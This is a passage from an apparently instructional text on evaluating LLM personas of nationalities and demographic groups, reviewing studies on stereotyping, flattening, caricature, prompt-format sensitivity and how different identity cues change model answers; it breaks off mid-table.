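A persona can get a country's average roughly right by giving every simulated citizen the same predictable answer. Critics call such personas stereotypes, but the word covers several faults that each need a separate test. A Moroccan persona may speak as outsiders imagine Moroccans do, rather than as Moroccans actually do (misportrayal). A hundred simulated Moroccans may sound like one person (flattening within the group). Simulated Moroccans may also differ from simulated Finns more than the real populations do (caricature) or less (flattening between groups).

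Caricature and flattening can occur together, because the variation in answers from several countries has two parts:

total variance = variance between the country averages + average variance within countries.

Suppose real Moroccans average 4 on a ten-point scale and real Finns average 6, with a standard deviation of 2 in each country. The variance is then 1 between the countries and 4 within them. If the simulated averages are 3 and 7 and the standard deviation is only 0.5, the variance is 4 between and 0.25 within. The simulated people are too similar to others from their own country and too different from those in the other, which is roughly what people mean by a stereotype. The total variance is still similar, at 5 for the real people and 4.25 for the simulated ones, so someone who checked only the overall spread would find little wrong.

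### Insiders and outsiders

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested directly whether models told to speak as a member of a group answer more like its members or like outsiders imagining them. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves. Others answered as they imagined a member of another group would, for example a white participant writing as a black person. The researchers also told four models, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of each identity. They collected 100 answers from each source and compared the models' answers with both sets of human answers.

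The answers were free text, so the result could depend on the measure of closeness. Wang and colleagues used six. Some compared words and word pairs, some compared sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near each other), and some compared positions on a five-point scale. They also deleted words such as "woman" so that the label could not create a match.

One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. Simulated white people were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of them, people with impaired vision in 18, and non-binary people in 16. Political questions gave 48 comparisons for each identity, and the counts were 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, and 15 for white people. When asked about immigration as a person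 with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border. This answer seems to be a sighted person's idea of how blindness would shape someone's politics.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. Online text rarely states its author's identity, and a phrase such as "a blind person" is at least as likely to come from someone who can see. White Americans seldom mention their race when writing about themselves, though other people mention it. The study did not include nationalities, but the same mechanism could plausibly affect them. A Moroccan writing for other Moroccans has little reason to mention her nationality, while a foreign travel writer describing her will mention it.

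This effect did not appear when people and models judged whether a post was toxic. That is mildly reassuring about persona judges, but Wang and colleagues attribute it to identity making little difference to the answers in these tasks.

### A hundred people with one answer

In the same experiment, nearly every model gave less varied answers than the human participants, for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points on the scale. Simulated non-binary people often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, while one real participant explained using both "he" and "they". Wang and colleagues expected this because training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, and the most likely answer is a typical one.

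They tried three alternatives to the plain label:

- *Names.* Replacing "black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of black participants, though not all the way. It helped less for white people.
- *Temperature.* With this setting raised to 1.4, GPT-4 produced gibberish, which did contain more unusual words than the human answers but was still less varied in meaning.
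- *Other kinds of persona.* When the aim is only to collect a wide range of responses, personas built on hobbies, personality types or even star signs did as well as demographic ones or better.

The third alternative suits a tester who wants many different attempts to break a model and doesn't need any of them to represent Morocco.

These models date from 2023, but newer ones have the same problem. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, wrote a profile for each of 2,414 real Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey, including their answers about values. A model then played 40 of them at a time, and each character chose one of several reactions to a scenario. On average, 69% of the characters chose the same option. When Özkan asked the model for the whole population's distribution in a single request, the most popular option received 36%.

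Both figures in that comparison come from a model rather than from Turks. In a past election, the largest party won 42.6% of the real vote, but 88.0% of the simulated individuals voted for it. Asking the model for the whole distribution gave a result much closer to the official one, though Özkan attributes this to the model having memorized a famous election. On survey questions, asking for the distribution overcorrected, raising the spread of answers from between 0.40 and 0.56 times the human spread to between 1.26 and 1.37 times. Changing the temperature had almost no effect, because it varies the wording of each reply without making the characters differ more from one another.

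### Too far apart or too close together

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced an early formal test for caricature. *Shachi* (2025), a simulation framework that later reproduced the test, describes its two parts. Individuation is whether one can tell the persona's text from a default persona's. Exaggeration is how far the text amplifies the features that link the persona to the topic. Cheng and colleagues found GPT-4 most prone to caricature when it played political or marginalised groups, and on general, uncontroversial topics. But if a group really is different, its persona should be distinguishable from the default, and the individuation score uses no data from real members of the group to show how different they are.

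*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the distance between simulated countries with the distance between real ones. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each question q and country c, find the share of respondents choosing each option. Call this distribution p_cq.
2. Average the distributions over the countries, giving each country equal weight, to get a common distribution p̄_q.
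3. Measure how far each country is from the common distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

   D(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(r), where H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

H is the entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly between two. D is 0 for identical distributions and never exceeds 1. The final result is the average D over all countries and questions in the simulated data, divided by the same average in the human data.

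A ratio of 100% means the simulated countries are as far apart as the real ones. A lower ratio indicates flattening between countries, and a higher one indicates caricature.

Chae and colleagues applied this to six World Values Survey questions in six countries, and to a 50-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion, in three countries. They tested four open models: Gemma 3, two sizes of Qwen 3.5 and the much older Llama 2. With two questionnaires, that makes eight combinations of model and questionnaire. Each model simulated 300 people per country with each of three kinds of persona.

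| Persona | Divergence between countries, as a share of the human level | Combinations in which it had the lowest ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| Country label only, as in Tao and colleagues' cultural prompting | 184–501% | 0 of 8 |
| One-line character placed in the country and expanded into a profile | 44–99% | 2 of 8 |
| Long list of traits, beliefs and habits, plus the country | 14–59% | 6 of 8 |

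The ordinary error in the last column is the average divergence between each simulated country and the same country in real life. The detailed personas usually do better on this measure, but they erase much of the difference between countries. With the larger Qwen model on the World Values Survey, for example, their error was 0.085, compared with 0.247 for the country label. But the divergence between their simulated countries was only 27% of the human divergence, while the country label produced 439%.

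Both results can hold because people in different countries answer these questions in broadly similar ways. Chae and colleagues replaced every country's distribution in the human data with the common one, so that Kenya and Germany became identical. The resulting error was only 9.3% of the language models' median error on the World Values Survey, and 2.3% on the personality test. A researcher who picks the simulation with the smallest error could therefore easily pick one with hardly any national differences.

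### Reading the ratio

The percentages look more dramatic than the differences in opinion behind them. For example, suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another would answer yes to a yes-or-no question, but the simulation gives 70% and 30%. The gap doubles from 20 points to 40. The common distribution is an even split in both cases, but each country's divergence from it rises from 0.0073 to 0.0303, so the simulated divergence is about 415% of the real one.

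Divergence (D) grows roughly with the square of the gap. For two countries at 50% plus and minus d, with d written as a fraction, D is close to d²/(2 ln 2), so doubling d roughly quadruples D. When Chae and colleagues widened the gaps in the human data by half, the ratio rose to between 231% and 254%, which fits this pattern. The square root of the ratio therefore gives a rough estimate of how large the simulated gaps were compared with the real ones. By this estimate, the country label made differences about 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as real ones, and the detailed personas shrank them to between 0.4 and 0.8 of their real size.

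The ratio can also rise because answers vary too little within each country. If every simulated person gave their country's majority answer, the rates in the example would be 100% and 0%, and the ratio would pass 4,200%, even though the model had the majority right in both countries. A country label gives 300 simulated people the same one-line prompt, so their answers probably vary little, which may account for some of the apparent caricature.

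The ratio doesn't depend on which country has the higher rate. If the simulated rates were 40% in the first country and 60% in the second, the score would be a perfect 100% even though the order would be backwards. Chae and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the ratio with a check on the order of countries. They also warn against using the ratio as a general measure of quality.

The researchers also drew their detailed personas' religion, education, politics and other traits from one fixed list, regardless of country. This built in some flattening, because the simulated Indians and Germans had the same mix of traits, and only the country's name and how the model responded to it could separate them.

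Traits taken from a country's real residents avoid this handicap, and studies that used them found more mixed results. Nationality added little to the value personas of Abels and colleagues, apparently because the real values already carried much of the same information, but it made a large difference to personas consisting of age, gender and education. In the 28-country study by Suchecki and Florès, country accounted for 6.0% of the variation in human answers. Measured against the same human variation, the figure was 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for GPT-5-mini, so Gemini gave country somewhat too much weight and GPT-5-mini gave it too little.

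### People who match no one

A simulation could match a population's answers to each question and still combine those answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half of a population thinks religion is important and abortion is never justified, and the other half disagrees with both statements. A simulation that draws the two answers separately, each with a 50% chance of agreement, would match the totals, but about half of its simulated people would agree with one statement and not the other, which nobody in the real population does.

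Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this with 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from an American election survey. They treated each person's full set of answers as a point and calculated

coverage gap = (distance from a real person to the nearest simulated one) / (distance from a real person to the nearest other real one),

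using the 95th percentile of each distance, so that the result reflects people whom the simulation covers badly. The comparisons were within demographic groups, such as women in their thirties. A value of 1 means that the simulated people are as good a match as a fresh sample of real ones.

| Source of the comparison respondents | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
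| Statistical model of the answers and the links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human frequencies | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six language models did worse than drawing each answer separately, a method not designed to produce coherent people. The comparison favours the statistical methods, which had access to the answers they were meant to match. But when Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the language models' answers to fit the human frequencies on every question, the gap fell only to between 1.13 and 1.23. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4 narrowly beat the separate draws on the election survey, but none beat the statistical model in the second row.

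The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 and two Google models produced people close to typical respondents and left out the unusual ones, which fits the common idea of a stereotype. On the election survey, GPT-5.4-nano and two other models also produced people unlike any respondent. All the respondents lived in the United States, so the study does not show whether coverage is worse for Moroccans.

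Suchecki and Florès suggest that simulated people come out typical because of "over-determination", meaning that the facts in a persona determine the simulated answer far more than the same facts determine a real person's. A profile explains 19.2% of the variation in human answers. The same facts produced variation in simulated answers equal to 61.7% of the total human variation for Gemini and 46.8% for GPT-5-mini.

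The models relied most on whichever fact about a persona sounded most like the question. Real people who valued nature tended to feel more personally responsible for reducing climate change. That value accounted for 24.9% of the predictable variation in the human answers, but 53.5% in Gemini's and 62.4% in GPT-5-mini's. A simulated nature lover accepts responsibility much more reliably than a real one, who may also think that the matter is up to governments or that it's too late. On whether children should learn obedience, differences between personas alone produced more variation than the real population had in total. The models exaggerate differences between kinds of people, and this can happen within a single country.

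When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential facts for each question from GPT-5-mini, the share of answers falling on the most common option rose from 45% to 55%. A one-line national persona leaves out almost everything about the individual. If the result carries over, answers from such a persona will seem just as certain as those from a detailed one, though they are based on much less information.

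### The same person in another situation

A person who is frank with friends may be guarded with an official, and personality researchers find that much of the variation in behaviour is of this kind. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) offers a proof that a fixed persona cannot reproduce the part of this variation that is specific to an individual.

Suppose two Moroccans, Amina and Driss, rate how likely they are to follow a piece of health advice. Amina gives 8 out of 10 if it comes from a doctor and 4 if it comes from an official, while Driss gives 6 for both. Each averages 6, the doctor averages 7 and the official averages 5. To isolate what is special to a person in a situation, subtract the person's average and the situation's average, then add back the overall average:

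R = Y − (person's average) − (situation's average) + (overall average).

For Amina and the doctor, this gives 8 − 6 − 7 + 6 = 1. Some of that may be common to her type, since other people who distrust the state may react the same way. Harry and Feng subtract the part predictable from her type and call the remainder Δ. Their proof applies only to Δ and has two main assumptions.

- The persona contains no information about Δ beyond the person's demographics and general type.
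- The situation in which researchers observe the person contains no such information either.

The output of a fixed-persona simulation depends only on the persona, the situation and random noise. Under some technical independence conditions, none of these carries information about Δ, so the simulated reaction cannot correlate with Δ. A bigger model would not help, because the prompt does not contain the missing information.

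For a bare national label, the first assumption holds almost by definition. The model gets the same sentence for Amina and Driss, and that sentence contains no information about which of them distrusts officials. The assumption is much less safe for rich personas, because a fixed profile could state that Amina follows doctors and ignores officials, and a two-hour interview might well reveal this. Harry and Feng acknowledge such cases, but they write in their summary that the limit applies however detailed the persona is. That is true only if the detail leaves out how the person reacts to different situations.

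The second assumption holds when a tester asks everyone the same questions, but not when people choose their own situations, as users do when they decide which problems to take to a chatbot.

Harry and Feng also give a bound for when the assumptions are only nearly true. If the persona leaks ε₁ units of information about Δ and the situation leaks ε₂, then

|covariance of the simulated reaction with Δ| ≤ 4M² √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2),

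where M is the largest possible size of either quantity. The bound is loose. With M equal to 1, a total leak of 0.01, about a seventieth of the information in a coin toss, allows a covariance of up to 0.28, when the most that could ever occur is 1. A small leak need not matter, but the mathematics doesn't rule out that it does.

Their proposed alternative first picks an identity for the situation, such as "parent" or "medical sceptic", and then has the model act it out. This could make simulated people more changeable. But the program picks the identity from the situation and stored facts about the person, so by the same argument it can reproduce Δ only if those facts already contain the information.

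The experiments fit this reading. Harry and Feng used Claude Haiku 4.5 to simulate 1,667 Reddit users, each with posts in three different forums. Differences between people accounted for about 1% of the variation in the real users' measured personality traits, compared with 91% for fixed personas and 29% for the alternative. The fixed personas were clearly too rigid, though some of the variation within real people may be error from the automatic tool that scored their posts. On the quantity in the proof, the correlation with Δ was 0.026 for fixed personas and 0.004 for the alternative. The test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more, so it cannot distinguish the two methods.

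In a second experiment, the model played black American adults reading advertisements for a clinical trial. Whatever the advertisement offered, the ratings from fixed personas stayed near 2 out of 5 for people who distrusted the healthcare system, 3 for those who felt neutral about it and 4 for those who trusted it. In the original survey of 829 people, the effect of trust depended on the advertisement.

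A national persona may still capture a reaction that Moroccans share, such as trusting doctors more than officials, but it can't show how many Moroccans are like Driss.

### When the average is enough

A defender of personas could reply that even a stereotype may be accurate on average. That would be enough for some purposes. Suchecki and Florès recommend simulated respondents for trying out the wording of questions, comparing broad segments of a population and suggesting ideas to test on people, none of which requires a convincing individual.

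Accuracy on average still has to be shown for the specific question being studied. In their data, differences between kinds of people were overall 1.15 times the human size for Gemini and 0.91 times for GPT-5-mini, but Gemini doubled the differences in trust and shrank those in political interest to about a quarter. The average answer was also off by around half a standard deviation on a typical question. Nearly 89% of GPT-5-mini's simulated Europeans were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of real ones. Anyone relying on the average therefore needs to compare it with human answers to the same question, or to very similar ones, and to include the gap between countries if the conclusion depends on it.

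Whether a persona's answer is good enough also depends on how the tester will use it. Suppose that readers in two countries rate a post for offensiveness from 1 to 5. In one country everybody gives it a 3. In the other, half give it a 1 and half a 5. A persona that answers 3 matches the average in both countries, which is enough for a tester who wants to rank posts by average rating. But suppose a post needs a warning when a third of readers find it extremely offensive. This post then needs a warning only in the second country, and the persona's answer doesn't show that. Many safety rules also depend on more than the average, because they exist to protect a minority that most people's reactions would not reveal.

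## Does the result survive a change of wording or cue?

A prompt can signal a user's nationality through a statement such as "The user is Moroccan", a first name such as Maryam, or a question written in Arabic. If the model's answers change with only one of these cues, the tester learns something about that cue but much less about how the model treats Moroccans. Rewording the statement tests a result's reliability, and switching to another cue tests its convergent validity. Most of the detailed evidence comes from prompts that don't specify a nationality or from American racial and gender groups, so it only partly applies to nationality labels.

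### The format of the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) changed details of survey questions that should not affect the answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions with four possible answers each. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the prompt asked for the number of the chosen option or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, many of the resulting shifts in the average answer exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data, so reversing a list could move a model further than a typical country is from the international average.

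In a second experiment, the models judged pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, individualist or collectivist. Requiring an explanation before the rating had the largest effect, shifting the preference between long-term and short-term attitudes by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the preference about hierarchy by only 0.015. So a tester can't assume that a format will have the same effect on every topic.

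Such shifts don't necessarily ruin a comparison between nationalities. For a given wording w, the tester wants

D_w = (answer with the Moroccan label) − (answer with the Finnish label).

If reversing the options adds 0.2 to the answers under both labels, D_w stays the same. A change of wording affects the comparison only when it shifts the two labels' answers by different amounts. The format experiments with survey questions measured the models' own answers, so they show that a model's absolute position is unstable, but not how stable the differences between labels are. This instability is a bigger problem for a persona used as a simulator, whose answers have to match a survey, than for one used as a stimulus.

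In one case, though, a change of format did remove a difference between nationalities. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by country when it had to choose which people to save. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. They also got a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale that forced a preference, but when they added a neutral option in the middle, GPT-4o chose it every time.

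Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice largely creates the preference it seems to reveal. That may be too strong, because a model could have a slight lean that appears only when it has no neutral option. Either way, a report that GPT-4o ranks nationalities is incomplete unless it states the answer format. Safety tests can create the same problem by sorting every reply into "refused" or "answered".

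Khan and colleagues also asked the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries, using two prompts. One came from earlier research on cultural personas. The other was optimised by software that used half of the questions to search for the instructions and worked examples that best reproduced human answers. The average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between people in different countries with the borrowed prompt, and 1.94 times with the optimised one. By this measure, a survey of people in another country is usually a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to answer as someone from that country.

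The figure of 6.14 is suspiciously high. If the standard deviation between countries on a typical question is 0.114, two countries differ by about 0.16. An error 6.14 times that size would cover nearly the whole scale, while random answers would give a ratio of only about 2.5. Perhaps the two measures of spread are not comparable, or the models got the direction of many answer scales wrong, as Qwen did in Wang's study. The ratio of 1.94 implies a typical error of about 0.3, which is more believable and supports the same conclusion. It also fits Wang's finding that the average of neighbouring countries did better than a persona.

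### The tone of the instruction

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, express this kind of instability as a single number. They gave 12 models the ten questions behind the map of values that Tao and colleagues used, under 30 different system prompts. Each prompt told the model that it was a human being, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, with small variations such as "average" or "typical". For each model m and question q, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

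NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten runs of the same prompt, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. When the ratio exceeds 1, a single run of the question isn't enough to reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

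The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that Nguyen and Ahmad could score, and reached 5.56 in the worst case. The test is strict because it adds the two kinds of noise together, even though independent errors partly cancel. For example, a σ_seed of 0.3 and a σ_prompt of 0.4 add up to 0.7, but the usual formula for independent errors gives √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, about the same as the average distance between GPT-4o's default answers and those of real countries in the study by Tao and colleagues (2.42 units). Qwen 2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11 units. Larger models weren't consistently steadier. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

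A low ratio doesn't guarantee steady answers either. Most models had low ratios on whether homosexuality is justifiable, partly because several always chose the top of the scale. But 25 of 29 rewordings changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer, though typically by only about a point on a ten-point scale.

The study is of limited use for testing national personas, for two reasons. Its 30 prompts described a generic human being, so none compared people of different nationalities. Despite its name, σ_culture measures how much models differ from one another. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer to a question, the ratio would be high even for a model whose answers barely varied.

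A tester of national personas would need to divide the noise by the spread of one model's answers across national labels, not by the spread between models. Suppose the two kinds of noise add up to 0.6 points on some question. If models differ from one another by 1 point, the ratio is 0.6 and the question passes. If a single model's answers for different countries differ by only 0.4 points, the ratio is 1.5 and the question fails. The spread across country labels may be larger than in this example, because the simulated countries in the study by Chae and colleagues were further apart than the real ones. Exaggerated differences are easier to detect above the noise, so a persona can be reliable because it exaggerates.

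Changing a question to avoid refusals can also make it less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because one model refused the original question, "How important is God". When they restored the original wording, the median ratio for that question fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

### Persona formats and placebos

The persona itself can take several forms. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) tested demographic prompts with seven models on seven datasets and found that the results depended strongly on how the prompt was formulated and on the model family. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared the formats in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They reviewed 47 earlier papers and found three common ways to assign a role: "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", and a short interview in which the persona states her gender and ethnicity. Researchers also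 described the group in three ways, using a plain phrase, labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'") or a name such as Ms. Garcia. Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations on five open models.

The format had a large effect on free text. When English prompts asked Gemma 3 to "think of" a Hispanic persona described with a plain phrase, it wrote 69.5% of the self-descriptions in a language other than English, compared with none in the interview format. Names and interviews also reduced the number of words, such as "heritage" and "resilience", that set a group's self-descriptions apart from those of white or male personas.

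A name may produce a less stereotyped persona only because the model doesn't connect the name with the group. Lutz and colleagues saw signs of this when surnames common among black Americans led to characters living in France. This explanation can't apply to the interview, which identifies the group explicitly.

Survey answers changed much less. For the best model, OLMo 2 7B, the average distance from the real group's opinions was 0.12 with an interview and a plain description, and 0.14 with most other formats. Random answers scored 0.25. Two larger models did worse than random answers on average, mainly because they put nearly all their probability on a single option. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the persona's format. A tester who measured only survey answers would call the persona fairly robust and miss the larger changes in its self-descriptions.

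Researchers can test whether a change comes from the demographic content by adding facts that should have no effect. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, call these facts placebos and credit the idea to Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), who had studied cultural prompts about subjects such as food. Schäfer and colleagues told GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate texts for offensiveness or politeness as a person with a given gender, race, age, occupation and education. Placebo prompts instead gave the person's height, star sign, house number, favourite colour and something they enjoyed.

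The demographic profiles changed GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.19 points out of five for offensiveness and 0.25 for politeness. Some placebo profiles changed them more, especially for offensiveness, which is a reason not to attribute the whole 0.19 to demographics.

These averages ignore the direction of each change. If a house number raises the rating of one post by a point and lowers that of another by a point, the average size of the change is 1, but the net effect is 0. Schäfer and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the placebo changes but did find one in some demographic changes. Claude's politeness ratings, for instance, moved by 0.16 points for judges aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 for those over 65. Their conclusion that demographics have a more systematic effect than irrelevant facts is plausible, but they ran each experiment only once and did not test whether these patterns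 exceeded chance.

### Four ways to signal the same group

Tonneau and colleagues ran the largest test of different cues. They used 14,440 questions about medical symptoms, salaries and employment law, written so that the right answer didn't depend on the user's race or gender. They signaled race by adding a first name, a statement such as "User is a Black male" or an earlier conversation with a real person, or by translating the question into African American dialect. The many names, statements and conversations gave each question about a thousand versions, for a total of 14.8 million prompts.

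For each question x, group g and cue c, they calculated the shift

s(x) = (average answer with the cue) − (average answer without it).

For example, this gives one list of shifts for black users and another for white users, with both groups identified by name. Tonneau and colleagues then measured how strongly the lists correlated.

| Lists of shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from two different sources | 0.99 |
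| Same race, conversations from two datasets | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Same race, conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same race, across different cue types overall | 0.66 |
| Black and white users, same cue | 0.98 |

Most of the shift in the lists came from adding a name or a page of earlier conversation, and little of it depended on whose name or conversation it was. A black and a white user with the same kind of cue had nearly the same list (0.98), while two black users with different kinds of cue had much less similar lists (0.66). If the models were reacting mainly to race, the two black users should have had the more similar lists.

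A correlation of 0.98 is still compatible with discrimination. If a model recommended exactly $1,000 less to black users on every salary question, its answers for the two groups would have a correlation of 1. To detect this difference, a tester has to compare the average answers.

When Tonneau and colleagues did so, names and earlier conversations usually produced little difference between black and white users. Explicit statements and dialect often produced a difference, but not always in the same direction. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues pointed in clearly opposite directions. With so many prompts, even tiny differences can be statistically clear, so this count makes the disagreement seem larger than it is. For a tester, it is more useful to know that a single cue pointed the opposite way from most of the others 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6%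 for gender.

The results also show why a second list of names is a weak check. The lists came from different sources and shared few names, yet they correlated at 0.99, so we can't use their agreement to predict the effect of a conversation or a dialect.

Part of the explanation is that cues change more than the race they signal. Earlier conversations made the prompts harder to read, and dialect made them easier. Readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and topic. The models' guesses about race, which the researchers asked for separately, predicted the answers in seven, and did so better than the race each cue was meant to signal. GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by $1,239 depending on whether it guessed that the user was black or white, but by only $238 depending on the intended race, too little to distinguish from chance.

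### A milder result from six cues

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between six persona cues, which at first seems much more reassuring. The researchers gave seven models 1,666 questions that included requests for advice, medical claims to check and moral dilemmas from an online forum. Four of the cues were a name or an explicit statement, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were an earlier conversation written by either a person or a model.

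Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers, whereas Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the answer the model gave without a cue and correlated the resulting shifts. Suppose each answer is the sum of a part that depends on the question, with variance 9, and a part that depends on the cue, with variance 1. If two cues have unrelated effects, the answers still correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, though the shifts correlate at 0. A software engineer in Seattle will get a higher salary recommendation than a cleaner under any cue, and Weeber and colleagues did find correlations above 0.98 for salaries.

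The milder reading is partly right, because for most questions the cue used to convey the user's identity makes little difference to the model's answer. A tester studying which symptoms lead a model to recommend a doctor can probably use any of the six cues. The choice of cue matters when the tester wants to know whether groups get different answers, because differences between groups are small compared with differences between questions.

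Weeber and colleagues also found that differences between groups depended heavily on the cue. They tested 24 combinations of task and attribute (age, gender or race) for significant differences between groups. An explicit statement in the user's message produced such differences in 20 combinations, real earlier conversations in 9, and a name in the system prompt in 1. Another cue produced exactly the same set of differences as the conversations in only 2 of those 9 combinations. On the moral dilemmas and a political writing task, explicit statements reversed the usual direction of the difference between black and white users.

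Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an explicitly stated fact about the user as a request for a tailored answer, even when the fact is irrelevant. If so, "I am Moroccan", written just before a question about ibuprofen, could change the answer more than the same fact would in an ordinary conversation. The test would still be accurate for people who introduce themselves that way, but it would overstate the effect on everyone else.

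The effect of position in the prompt is harder to judge. Weeber and colleagues found stronger effects when the information was in the user's message, while Neumann and colleagues had found more bias when it was in the system prompt. The two studies used different tasks and models, and nobody has settled which difference explains the conflict, so testers have good reason to try both positions.

### Countries, languages and names

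Both studies used American groups. Results for nationality could differ, partly because some correct answers depend on the country, such as which medicines are legal.

Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, compared two cues, a country label and a native language. They simulated an experiment in which 7,286 people from 14 European countries and Israel read a news story about the economy. Some versions blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Participants then rated how much the story persuaded them and made them want to act. The researchers had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, answer as each participant. For each country, they estimated how far ratings were above or below the average, and checked whether the real and simulated differences had the same sign.

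Without a country in the prompt, the signs agreed 51% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Adding the country of residence raised agreement to 70%, but some of the sizes were still badly wrong. On a seven-point scale, Greeks were 1.11 points more persuaded than average, but simulated Greeks were only 0.22 points more persuaded. Swedes were 0.78 points less persuaded than average, and simulated Swedes only 0.04.

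Kwok and colleagues then kept the country label and translated each prompt into the participant's language. Agreement on the country figures fell to a level indistinguishable from chance. Two controls help explain why.

- *Languages shuffled between countries.* All Greeks might get Dutch prompts and all Swedes Italian ones. Agreement was as poor as with the native languages.
- *Languages shuffled between individuals.* Every country got a mixture of languages. Agreement was about as good as when all the prompts were in one language.

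If a Greek prompt raises the model's ratings whichever persona it is playing, and only simulated Greeks get Greek prompts, the increase looks like a Greek national trait. Assigning languages to simulated individuals at random spreads such effects evenly across countries, so they mostly cancel. The prompt language did change GPT-3.5's answers, but it did not bring them closer to the answers of people who speak that language.

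Durmus and colleagues also found that translation did not bring a model's answers closer to those of the matching country. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports a different result for newer models, which it compared with Chinese and American participants on the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about morality. Prompting the models in Chinese and telling them to be from China each made them more similar to the Chinese participants. Because the study covered only two countries, it can't show whether prompting newer models in Greek or Hebrew would also help.

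A small study of more recent models used cues about the user instead of role-play. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a disagreement with a manager. Some prompts added a sentence such as "I am from India", and some were in the user's language. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (favouring the family or group) to 5 (favouring the individual).

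Switching from English to the native language, with the country stated in both cases, lowered Claude's scores by 0.14 points and raised Gemini's by 0.14. GPT-5.4's change was too small to distinguish from chance. These results are weak because the two judging models agreed only moderately (correlation 0.575), and after the usual correction for testing three models, Claude's result would be borderline significant and Gemini's would not be significant. The judges might also score advice in Hindi differently from the same advice in English, but that alone couldn't explain why the two models moved in opposite directions, since the same judges scored both. If the pattern holds, testers couldn't use language as a substitute for a country label or assume that it affects every model the same way.

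Names also differ in how much they change a model's answers. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) put 900 popular first names from 30 countries into system prompts and asked five models for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. They measured how often the suggestions favoured the name's culture, and subtracted the rate for prompts without a name. With Llama 3.1, Korean and Russian names raised the rate by about 40 to 50 percentage points, while Irish, Brazilian and Philippine names lowered it slightly.

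Many first names are also used in several countries, and the models tended to favour one of them. With Maryam, which was on both the Iranian and Moroccan lists, the rate was 6.6% for Iran and 2.0% for Morocco. With Mark, it was 10.1% for the United States and under 1% for Canada. A tester who used Maryam to represent Moroccans might therefore be measuring how the model treats Iranians.

This makes a null result hard to interpret. If Korean names changed a model's refusals and Irish names didn't, the model might treat Koreans differently, or it might have failed to connect the Irish names with Ireland. Asking the model to guess the nationality helps a little. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026) had models recall famous people with a given name and combined their nationalities, which identified the right country out of 99 with 0.817 accuracy. But a model that can work out a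 nationality when asked may not do so while answering an unrelated question.

### Separating the nationality from the sentence

A tester can combine these controls in one experiment. In the earlier example, the model refused 4% of the 500 harmless questions about medicines when it had no note about the user. Suppose further tests gave the following refusal rates.

| Information about the user | As a statement in the message | As a name in the model's memory |
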